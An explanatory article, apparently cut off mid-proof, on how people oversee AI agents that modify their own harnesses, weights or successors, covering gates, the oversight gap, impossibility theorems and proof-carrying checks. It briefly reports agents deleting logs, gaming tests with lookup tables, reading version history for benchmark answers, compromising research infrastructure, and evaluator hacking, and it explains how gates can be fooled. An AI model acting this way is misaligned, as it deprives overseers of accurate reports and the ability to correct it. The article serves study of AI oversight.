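# Human oversight of AI-modified and self-improving software: what overseers need to know and how they learn it

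## What self-modifying software is and what its overseers do

Self-modifying software changes the instructions it runs on. Programmers wrote small self-modifying programs for the earliest stored-program computers, but the term now mostly concerns AI agents, systems in which a large language model reads files, runs commands and writes code until it reaches a stopping point. An agent can edit any program it has permission to open, sometimes including the programs that make it work. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to improve itself might set off an "intelligence explosion", with each improvement making the next one easier. Parts of that loop are now routine. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of its newly merged code as of May 2026.

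An overseer is a person responsible for checking, approving, limiting or reversing the changes an AI system makes to software. What overseers need to know depends a good deal on what the system is changing.

### Four things an AI system may change

The simplest case is an AI changing other people's code. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in requests between programs by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it, and Anthropic adds that people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads. Anyone checking the fixes faces the same difficulty. But this work doesn't change the agent itself, and each fix leaves a diff, a line-by-line record of what it added and removed, that a person can read.

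An agent may also change its own harness, which is the ordinary code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent. The harness controls how much of the earlier work the model sees, which commands it can run, and what checks come before it stops. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, a coding agent edits its own codebase. The system tests each edited version on a coding benchmark and keeps the successful ones in an archive from which later versions descend. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe how agents of this type replaced their own file-editing tools with ones that target particular lines. People can read these changes too, but after each change, the agent that makes the next one differs from the agent that somebody checked.

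Weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its behaviour, and nobody can read them like code. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, trace the first widely noted recursive training loop to a system named Self-Rewarding Language Models. In this system, a model answers prompts, grades its own answers and trains on the grades, so the next version both answers and grades differently. A diff of the two versions would list a vast number of changed weights without showing how the model's behaviour had changed, so overseers have to judge the change by what the model does afterwards.

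AI systems can also carry out research that produces a model's successor. A-Evolve-Training, another system in the survey by Chen and colleagues, ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks with no person in the loop. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes behaviour after the model has learned from bulk text. The system proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and chose what to keep. Its entry placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. People had still set the objective and the range of permitted changes, and the division of labour at AI companies looks similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate). It reports that the use of agents is growing throughout, but that high-level planning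 is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

A self-modifying agent is one that can change its own harness, its own weights or the training of its successor. The line between self-modification and ordinary coding is blurry. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, found faster routines for multiplying matrices, and Google used AlphaEvolve's discoveries in its own AI infrastructure. These are nominally changes to ordinary code, but they also feed into the development of later models, so an overseer cannot tell from a file's name how far a change to it will reach.

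### One round of the loop

Most of these systems follow the same cycle. Shah and Kathrotia, writing about harnesses, divide it into diagnosing, proposing, validating and deploying. For example, a common failure in coding agents is declaring a task finished before running any tests. To diagnose such failures, the system runs the agent on a set of practice tasks, keeps a full log of each run, and groups the failures that share a cause. A proposer, which may be the agent's own model or a separate coding agent, then writes a change, such as a few lines that block the agent from finishing until the tests have run.

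Next, an automatic or human procedure called a gate accepts or rejects the change. An automatic gate runs the modified agent and compares its results with the old agent's, ideally on held-out tests, whose content and results the proposer never sees while searching for improvements. If the gate accepts the change, the modified agent replaces the old one or joins an archive of variants, and the next round starts from there. The proposer's own account of the problem is weak evidence that the change fixes it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) observes that a written diagnosis can name the cause of a failure while the revision repairs nothing.

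Shah and Kathrotia write the aim of the loop as a constrained maximisation, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\max_h \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le B \;\text{ and }\; G(h, h_0) = 1.$$

Here $h$ is the candidate harness and $\tau$ is the record of one run. $R$ is 1 if the run passes an external check and 0 if not, $C$ is the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) the run uses, and $B$ is the budget. $G$ is the gate, which equals 1 only if the new code actually runs and the candidate does no worse than the starting harness $h_0$ on held-out tasks. The expression has no term for whether any person understands $h$.

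$R$ is also a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the gap between the two can matter a great deal. In a report on AI agents that work on a model's alignment training, Anthropic cautions that evaluations such as Petri, its automated tool for testing how a model behaves, are only proxies for real-world misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend.

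Gates can also let bad changes through because they test too few cases or screen many proposals. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes candidate rules for its own behaviour, and the surrounding software keeps a rule only if it passes a test of its effects. The test replays at most two protected cases per round, so side effects elsewhere can go undetected. The risk of a wrong acceptance also grows with the number of proposals. If a gate wrongly accepts 5% of useless changes, the chance that it accepts at least one of twenty independent useless proposals is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive proposal a smaller share of a fixed error budget, which bounds the total risk however many proposals there are.

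Computability theory proves that no automated check can judge every possible program correctly, so designers prevent the software that proposes changes from altering certain things. The agent in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) may propose changes to four sets of prompts and to its model of how its environment behaves. It may not change the code that runs the harness, the tasks and their evaluator, the rollback mechanism, or any permission or security rule.

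### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes, one of which is what the system improves. On that axis, 393 papers are about improvement during use, which ranges from an agent redrafting an answer to an agent rewriting its harness. Another 340 are about training with data or rewards that the model itself generates, and 318 are about the evaluator, meaning whatever turns a candidate into a quality score. A further 139 are about AI research, and the remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. The evaluator deserves its own category because a system that can alter its evaluator can redefine what counts as an improvement.

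The second axis is who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite selects the changes, while people audit outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers put the human on the loop. The proportions deserve little weight, because they partly reflect the survey's search terms, and because the most advanced practice is inside companies and is visible only where they publish it. The distinction is still useful because reviewing every change requires knowing the code, while auditing outcomes requires a different skill, knowing how far to trust the automatic signal.

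### What overseers do

Oversight begins before any change exists, when someone specifies what the system is for and what it must leave alone. A specification states precisely what a program must do, but not how. Writing a good one requires knowing what users want and how a search can satisfy the wording of a goal but miss its purpose.

Whoever approves a change is responsible for its effects and so has to be able to predict them. That requires knowing which other parts of the program rely on the altered lines, what happens on unusual input, and what protection the change removes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approval without comprehension is meaningless and shows how easily people can approve a change they don't understand. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research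 and development work, which on the scale Anthropic used means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The person can do all of this without understanding the result, although correcting the AI's course requires noticing that something has gone wrong.

To test a change well, an overseer needs a sense of what the tests cannot detect. Shah and Kathrotia cite searches that produced lookup tables, which stored the expected answers. These programs passed every visible check and failed completely on new inputs. To monitor the system, an overseer needs to know how it normally behaves and who can write to its logs, because agents have sometimes deleted logs. Warning signs include a large gap between visible and hidden test results, and a command that reads a project's version history, which may contain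 the human solution to a benchmark problem.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that stopping a system can be complicated. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service used for its training, which runs programs in separate compartments. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions. Somebody had to know which service to switch off and what else would stop with it. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class training runs fell by 59.2%, but a rise in runs on other models offset about 85% of the drop. An overseer who halts one project therefore also has to ask what its computers will be used for next.

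Reverting a change means restoring an earlier version. This is easy for a single file but much harder once the fault has spread beyond it. The overseer then needs a record of which copies, shared tools, training data and later models came from the faulty version. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw that has passed into a trained model is costly to fix, because the model must be retrained, and that the flaw may go undetected.

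Overseers draw on four bodies of knowledge to perform these acts. Algorithms and logic help them reason about what a program will do on inputs nobody has tried, and recognise questions that no procedure can settle. Formal verification involves stating what a program must do so exactly that a computer can check a proof that the program does it. Learning theory covers how well results on seen examples predict results on unseen ones, and therefore how far a test score can be trusted after many attempts to raise it. Systems architecture covers how the parts of a large system depend on one another, including which permissions each part has and what fails when one of them stops.

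### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of AI research as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. The oversight gap is the oversight the process needs minus the oversight it gets. They treat the capacity for oversight separately, because a company with able reviewers and good tools may still skip the review to save time or money.

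Automation can increase the need for oversight while reducing the capacity to provide it. The need grows when agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people did, when they make more errors, or when single decisions carry higher stakes. Capacity shrinks if companies employ fewer researchers, if results become harder to follow, or if the remaining researchers lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. Handing the coding to agents can do both, since it gives reviewers more to check and takes away the practice they learned from.

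Other factors could narrow the oversight gap. Agents leave extensive logs, developers can monitor them continuously, which human workers would not tolerate, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. Automation also frees researchers' time for oversight, although Chan and colleagues note that companies may spend that time on making models more capable. Chan and colleagues track changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much delay and expense oversight is worth. The gap is therefore a way to organise measurements, and nobody can yet state its size as a single number.

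This kind of gap is more dangerous in a self-modifying agent than in other software because each round inherits what the last one accepted. If an agent's harness acquires a change that drops some failed tests from its reports, the gate judges the next proposals with that flaw in place. It lets through changes it would once have rejected, and some of those may weaken it further. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in training a model's weights. When a model's confidence shapes its own rewards, training over-rewards the mistakes it is most confident about, and so strengthens them. Anthropic describes how misalignment that now appears only rarely could build up from one generation of models to the next, becoming more common and harder to explain, until people could no longer control the systems. If AI systems by then also ran the monitoring and much of the computing, people might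 have no trusted version to go back to and no independent way to find out that they needed one.

Researchers have observed the self-reinforcing errors at small scale, but the catastrophe is only projected. Later rounds can also remove faults. Midway through, A-Evolve-Training detected that its development score was reaching record highs while its results on the external target stayed flat, and it began to treat high development scores as evidence against a candidate. But it had an external target to compare with, which overseers cannot count on having.

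### Kinds of evidence

Proofs can establish what any procedure could or could not do, but only under assumptions that may not hold in a working company. Experiments on self-modifying agents show what a self-modification loop did on particular tasks, and they often show less than their titles suggest. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% evaluated the result on tasks that had not been used to select changes, and 22% audited two or more reruns of the whole loop. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, four compared the earlier and later procedures from the same starting point and with the same budget.

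Controlled experiments on human checkers can isolate a cause, but they usually last hours and use tasks the experimenters chose. Observation of working teams covers real work, but many things change at once, which makes causes hard to isolate. Staff surveys are affected by respondents' errors. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report. It noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions and found that the company had counted one missing response as a "no". Case reports can show that something is possible but provide little evidence of how often it happens, particularly when the company involved decides which cases to publish. Studies of learning can measure what people still know after the AI assistance is gone, but they seldom cover the years it takes to become a good reviewer.

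## Theory: what can be checked about a program that rewrites itself

An automatic gate has to reach a verdict in finite time, but the program under review may run indefinitely, on inputs nobody has tried. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that under these conditions no gate can judge self-modifications without error if it has to handle every possible program. A gate can avoid error if someone first limits how long each program may run and how many proposals there may be, but its verdicts then cover only what happens within those limits. The paper's contribution is to apply decades-old proof techniques to gates.

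### A gate that makes no mistakes

In this model an agent is a program. The current program is $p$, a proposed replacement is $q$, and $J$ is a score for what a program really does, which may be impossible to compute. A certifier is an automatic gate $V$ that takes any pair $(p,q)$, always halts, and outputs 1 to accept the change or 0 to reject it. A perfect certifier would have two properties:

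$$\text{soundness: } V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p), \qquad \text{completeness: } J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1.$$

A certifier is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, because a certifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Moser and colleagues prove that no certifier has both, even for a very crude score that gives a program 1 if it halts on the input 0 and outputs 1, and gives it 0 otherwise. Suppose somebody has built a sound and complete certifier $V$ for this score. Let $p$ be a program that simply outputs 0, so that its score is 0. The candidate $q$ does the following on input 0:

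1. Run $V$ on the pair $(p,q)$.
2. If $V$ accepts, output 0.
3. If $V$ rejects, output 1.

If $V$ accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and scores no higher than $p$, so $V$ has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If $V$ rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1, so $V$ has rejected a real improvement. Since $V$ always halts, one of these must happen, so $V$ cannot be both sound and complete.

The candidate must pass $V$ a copy of its own text. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that programs can do this even without access to their own files. An agent with permission to open its own files can read the text directly.

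The argument works for far more realistic scores. It requires only that the score depend on what a program does rather than how it is written, and that one possible behaviour score higher than another. Benchmark success rates and expected reward in a changing environment both qualify. A gate that tried to track exactly what people want would therefore fail in the same way, so choosing a better proxy score doesn't solve the problem.

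A closely related theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever output a customer's password. Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, and an algorithm can easily check whether a program is under a hundred lines long. Once $p$ is fixed, "scores higher than $p$" is a property of behaviour, so for certifiers the new result is close to a restatement of Rice's, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge.

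Their proof adds an explicit example of a program, $q$, that defeats the gate by running it and reacting to the verdict. If the gate accepts $q$, it behaves badly, and if the gate rejects $q$, it behaves well. They regard it as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a proposer learns what the gate rewards and supplies that instead of a real improvement. The parallel is only partial, because someone trying to slip a bad change past a reviewer doesn't need a program that becomes good on rejection. The proof needs this because rejecting $q$ is safe, so the gate fails in that case only by turning away a good program.

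### Search, chance and secrecy

A gate could be given the easier task of returning one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains any, rather than judging every candidate. This fails as well, even if the gate has access to the code that generates the list. The list could consist of a program $q$ followed by copies of $p$, where $q$ runs the gate on this same list, then outputs 0 if the gate picks $q$ and 1 if it doesn't. If the gate picks $q$, it has picked a program no better than $p$. If it picks anything else, or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

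Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, halts however they fall, and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. Then only finitely many sequences of flips matter for any one pair of programs. A deterministic program could run the gate on all of them, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete certifier, which cannot exist.

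Companies can also hide the gate's code from the proposer, which prevents it from deliberately building $q$. But the pairs on which the gate errs still exist, and the proposer may come across one by accident. The proposer also learns something about the gate from every verdict, and more from written review comments, so a gate that has screened thousands of proposals from one agent is much less hidden than it was at the start. Adding more AI reviewers does not solve the problem, because a single program can simulate the whole group and the same theorem then applies to that program.

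The theorems don't cover a gate that relies on a person's judgment, because a person is not a computable procedure in this model. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to ground some decisions outside the automatic loop. But it is a weak reason to trust human reviewers, because the theorems don't show that a person would judge $q$ correctly, and a person who approves whatever the automatic gate has passed adds no further check.

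### What a time limit restores and what it hides

Suppose the gate scores a program only on what it does in its first $T$ steps, considers at most $B$ proposals, and skips any proposal that takes too long to generate. The gate can then run $p$ for $T$ steps, do the same with each proposal in turn, and return the first one that scores higher than $p$. This procedure always finishes, and any program it returns has a higher score than $p$ within the limit. If all $B$ proposals arrive in time and at least one scores higher, the gate will find an improvement.

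The self-referential trick no longer works because the gate needs more than $T$ steps to run. A candidate that starts by running the gate runs out of steps before it can output anything, so it scores 0.

A procedure that always finishes may still take far too long. Moser and colleagues extend their result to agents that interact with an environment, where the gate has to check every possible sequence of events. If an agent can observe any of ten things at each of twenty steps, there may be $10^{20}$ sequences to check. A practical gate has to run a sample of them instead, so its verdict is subject to sampling error.

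The restored guarantee also applies only to the bounded score, which counts the tasks a program gets right within the time limit. The true score counts every task the program eventually gets right, and it can fall while the bounded score rises. For example, a program $p_0$ might solve all ten of its tasks but take slightly too long on each, and every update might then bring one task within the time limit and break another.

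| Version | Right within the limit (bounded score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| $p_4$ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| $p_5$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is perfect for the bounded score accepts all five updates, even though together they halve what the program can do. The pattern works for any even number of tasks. If there are $2k$, then after $k$ updates the program finishes half of them in time and gets the other half wrong. This happens without self-reference or any attempt to deceive. Held-out tests run under the same time limit would also miss the loss.

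Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the program is for. If users need an answer at once, a late one is worthless, and the bounded score is the right measure. But if the program looks for rare faults in other software, most of its value may come from the slow work. Overseers can reveal the decline by occasionally rerunning accepted versions with a longer time limit, so that the slow successes of earlier versions count again. Nobody yet knows how fast such a decline can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these reruns.

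### Proof before change: the Gödel machine

A gate can be sound without any time limit on the programs it judges if it demands a proof with each change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with a routine for solving problems, a routine that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what it may assume about its surroundings, and its utility function, which assigns a number to how well the machine can expect to do, including the cost of its own computing. The searcher generates candidate rewrites and proofs until some proof ends in a statement of this form:

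$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

Then the machine carries out the rewrite. The right-hand side of the inequality already accounts for every better rewrite the searcher might find later. So if the axioms are consistent, switching now is better than waiting for an alternative, and the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one. The machine can prove the inequality without calculating either side. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of one part of the proof searcher will save more time than the edit takes.

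The machine may rewrite its proof searcher, and might delete it to save time in a setting where the best strategy is to repeat one action for ever. Schmidhuber notes that the machine could also replace its utility function if the new one were provably better by the standard of the old one. An overseer would therefore have to get the axioms right before the machine started. If the utility function left out something people care about, a valid proof could justify a rewrite that destroyed that thing.

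A machine that accepts only improvements certified by a sound proof system will miss some real ones. To prove that $q$ beats $p$ under the crude score above, the machine has to prove that $p$ scores 0, which may mean proving that $p$ runs forever. A program can list, one after another, all the pairs for which a fixed proof system certifies an improvement, but no program can list all the pairs for which there is one. The certified list must therefore omit infinitely many real improvements, because if it omitted only finitely many, a programmer could complete it by adding them by hand.

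Schmidhuber doubts that limits such as Rice's theorem matter much in practice. He argues that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime, and that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much either. The last point is hard to accept as it stands, because engineers constantly make useful changes that they have only tested. So do systems named after his Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. A proof that a new harness makes an agent more useful would need axioms describing how a large language model behaves and what its users want, and nobody has such axioms.

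### Why a program cannot simply vouch for its successor

A Gödel machine that speeds itself up will often keep some form of its proof searcher. To prove that the rewrite is useful, it has to account for changes that the new version will make later. Its proof can rely only on the fact that the new version will have proved those changes useful. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it surprisingly difficult to conclude from this that the changes will be useful.

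Let $T$ be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

The formula in brackets expresses trust: if $T$ proves this statement, then the statement is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) spells out the consequence, which is that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove the statement. The proof uses another self-referential sentence:

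1. Construct a sentence $L$ that means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$".
2. If $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ also proves that it proves $L$, and the two together give a proof of $\varphi$. $T$ can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
3. Now assume trust, $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. With step 2, this gives $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$. But that is exactly what $L$ means, so $T$ has proved $L$.
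4. Having proved $L$, $T$ can prove $\Box L$, and step 3 then gives $\varphi$.

Nothing here depends on what $\varphi$ is. A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including that 0 equals 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent that acts only when the formal theory $T$ proves the action safe may consider building a successor with the same rule. It can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will take an action only if $T$ proves the action safe. But to approve the successor, the agent needs to know that the actions will actually be safe. This requires trusting $T$'s proofs about every action open to the successor, and by Löb's theorem the agent can do so only for actions that it can already prove safe.

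If an agent could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would hardly be more capable, so checking each action in advance would defeat the purpose of building a better one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, uses the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a successor without predicting its every action. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions in this way.

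The obvious solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. This works for only finitely many generations, and each generation can prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions in which the proof systems don't weaken below a fixed level, but these have an odd drawback. In one, the agent's proof system implies that a standard set of axioms for mathematics contradicts itself.

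Other proposals change what the agent has to believe. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces provability with "assertibility", which obeys different rules and lets a system affirm its own soundness. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know what they know. Step 2 then can't go from "$T$ proves it" to "$T$ proves that it proves it", so Löb's theorem no longer follows.

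Probability may offer a more natural way around the problem, since an agent that is only 99% sure of its conclusions never claims the certainty that causes it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results of this type in *Understanding Trust*. The first concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once, in a world where outcomes depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any plan that includes self-modification, there is one without it that has the same outward behaviour and so the same expected result. They find this unsatisfying because, when a single calculation determines all the agent's behaviour, no earlier version is really trusting a later one. For an agent that decides step by step, their proof has to assume that the agent's own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".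 They conclude that the field is a long way from giving significant practical advice.

A simpler option is to keep the gate outside the part of the program that changes. If every later version must submit its changes to the same unmodified gate, nobody has to establish that those versions reason soundly. Weaver similarly suggests restricting which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. The engineers who chose the gate still have to trust it, but they can examine that assumption without relying on the agent.

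### Making the proposer supply evidence

Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour on every possible input, but users often need to know only that a particular answer is right. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a witness, which is evidence that makes the answer easy to check. A separate checker program takes the input $x$, the answer $y$ and the witness $w$, and accepts only if $w$ proves that $y$ is correct for $x$.

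The standard illustration uses a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them. The problem is to colour each point red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The points might be jobs, the lines might join jobs that cannot share a machine, and the colours might stand for two machines. If a program reports that a colouring exists, it can output the colouring, and the checker needs only to look at each line once. If the program reports that none exists, it can output a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate round a loop, so in an odd loop two neighbours would end up with the same colour. The checker confirms that the loop's lines all belong to the graph and that their number is odd.

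Every graph that has no such colouring contains an odd loop, so a correct program can always give a witness for its answer, and it can find that witness while colouring the graph. It colours a first point red, that point's neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on. If it finds a line between two points of the same colour, that line and the routes back from its two ends to where the routes first meet form an odd loop.

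The checker has to be much simpler than the program it checks. *GraphTrials* (2024) sets out the formal conditions. One is that there must be a simple proof that an accepted witness guarantees a correct answer, though the paper notes that this condition is vague. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes how the developers of a library of graph programs adopted this approach around 1995 and rewrote all their algorithms to produce witnesses. After that, a wrong answer could go unnoticed only if the checker also accepted an invalid witness. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) removes most of this remaining risk by formally proving that the checkers are correct.

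Under this arrangement, an agent can rewrite its colouring routine a hundred times without any version having to pass a gate, because each answer comes with its own evidence. The overseer has to understand odd loops and the few lines of the checker, but not the routine. A bad version may produce only answers that fail the check, or never finish, so the system needs an older version to fall back on. The checker also tests only the answer, so a routine that returned correct colourings while deleting a log file would pass.

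Some answers need no witness because a random test is enough. Suppose a program claims that the product of two large square tables of numbers, the matrices $A$ and $B$, is $C$. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way for matrices with $n=1{,}000$ rows and columns takes $n^3$, or a billion, multiplications. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check. The checker picks a random column $r$ of $n$ zeros and ones and tests whether

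$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes $n^2$ multiplications, and the test does this three times, for about three million in total. If $C$ is right, the two sides always agree. If $C$ is wrong, then $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry, say in row $i$ and column $j$. If all the random digits except the $j$-th are fixed, changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the $i$-th entry of $Dr$, so at most one of the two choices can make the entry zero. The test therefore misses the error at most half the time.

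These chances multiply across independent trials, so after 20 trials the probability of accepting a wrong product is at most $2^{-20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. An overseer could use this to check the output of matrix routines like the ones AlphaEvolve discovered without following how they work. The checker has to draw its random columns after $C$ is fixed, since a program with access to them in advance could construct a wrong answer that passed. Because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, a practical version has to accept small differences between the two sides.

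Randomness did not help the general gate because no procedure can settle the question the gate was meant to decide. By contrast, multiplying $A$ by $B$ settles whether $AB=C$, and randomness only reduces the computation needed.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies the same division of labour to self-modification. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the programs it runs can change its rules. A proposed change can come from any source, including a language model, but it must come with a proof that a small proof checker accepts. The proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that programs that worked before still give the same results. One proposal made a number at the front of an expression mean multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 24. The system accepted it, and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3.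 Another proposal would have doubled every numerical result. That would change what existing programs do, so no valid proof exists, and the system rejected it.

The gate in Amin's system checks only that a change is a conservative extension, so it would admit a change that improves nothing. A proposer can realistically prove that a change meets this condition, while a person judges whether the change is worth having. The gate's criteria can also change, but only through another gate one level up, and the proof checker stays fixed throughout.

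Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that a proof of safety covers only the source code it was written for, so each modification needs a new proof. Yampolskiy suspects that proving a slightly modified program safe may be easier than proving an unfamiliar one safe from scratch.

### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results are about procedures that must work for all possible programs, and they don't make any particular program impossible to judge. Anyone can work out what a short program without loops will do, and much ordinary software repeats its steps a known number of times. The results also don't establish how often a real gate errs or rule out self-improvement.

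The theorems rule out only a check that is both sound and complete. A gate can still be sound if it rejects every change it cannot verify. This blocks some good changes but leaves the system no worse than it was, which is usually an acceptable tradeoff when the change affects permissions or monitoring. A company might choose differently for changes it can easily reverse.

Designers can also restrict the changes that a proposer may make. If an agent may only choose among 50 tested settings, a gate can try them all. Other possibilities that Moser and colleagues mention are gates with more computing power than the proposer and proposers that cannot react to the gate. Researchers do not yet know which restrictions restore which guarantees.

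### Questions to ask of a gate

Suppose an agent proposes a faster way to choose which tests to run after each change to its harness. The gate tries the old and new methods on 200 past changes, with a limit of ten minutes for each, and accepts the new method if it catches at least as many faults as the old one.

An overseer can start with the mistakes the gate is supposed to avoid, and ask what happens when a trial runs out of time. A gate that records this as "no fault found" accepts a change that the trial didn't settle. The overseer can also ask which faults would take more than ten minutes to appear, and when anyone last reran the accepted versions with a longer limit. Other questions are what the agent has learned about the gate from earlier verdicts, and whether it could identify the 200 changes the gate uses. In this case the overseer should also ask whether the next round will use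 the new method inside the gate, because later rounds would then inherit the method's mistakes.

The overseer can then ask whether the agent could supply better evidence than a score. For every test that the new method skips, the agent could list the files the test depends on, and a short program could confirm that the latest change touched none of them. Somebody would have to check that the lists were complete, for instance by having the operating system record which files each test opens. Even then, the evidence would show only that the skipped tests were irrelevant to the change. To judge whether the remaining tests check the right things, a person needs to know what the software is for.

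## Machine-checked proof: what it settles and what people must still judge

A certifying algorithm supplies evidence for one answer at a time, while formal verification proves, before a program runs, that it will meet its specification on every input. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a person or an AI agent has to supply the proof, and the checker only confirms that each step follows from the rules.

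### One sorting routine, from specification to proof

Suppose an agent wants to replace the routine that sorts lists of whole numbers. A specification usually has a precondition, which states what inputs the routine must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must hold of the output. This routine has to handle every finite list, so its precondition excludes nothing. If the output is a list $y$ with elements $y_1, \dots, y_m$, an obvious postcondition is that $y$ is in order:

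$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \cdots \le y_m.$$

But a routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A checker would accept a proof of that, and the proof would be correct. Some plausible repairs leave other holes:

| Postcondition | What a routine may return for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order, and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
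| In order, with no value missing and no new value | [1, 3] |
| In order, with each value as often as in the input | only [1, 3, 3] |

If $\#(v,x)$ is the number of times $v$ occurs in the input $x$, the missing condition is

$$\#(v,y) = \#(v,x) \quad \text{for every number } v.$$

Together the two conditions leave exactly one acceptable output for each input.

Insertion sort is a simple program that meets them. It starts with an empty list $r$, takes the elements of $x$ one at a time, and puts each into $r$ just before the first larger element, or at the end if there is none. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and still holds after every round. Here the invariant is that after $k$ rounds, $r$ is in order and contains exactly the first $k$ elements of $x$.

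1. Before the first round, $k=0$ and $r$ is empty, so the invariant holds.
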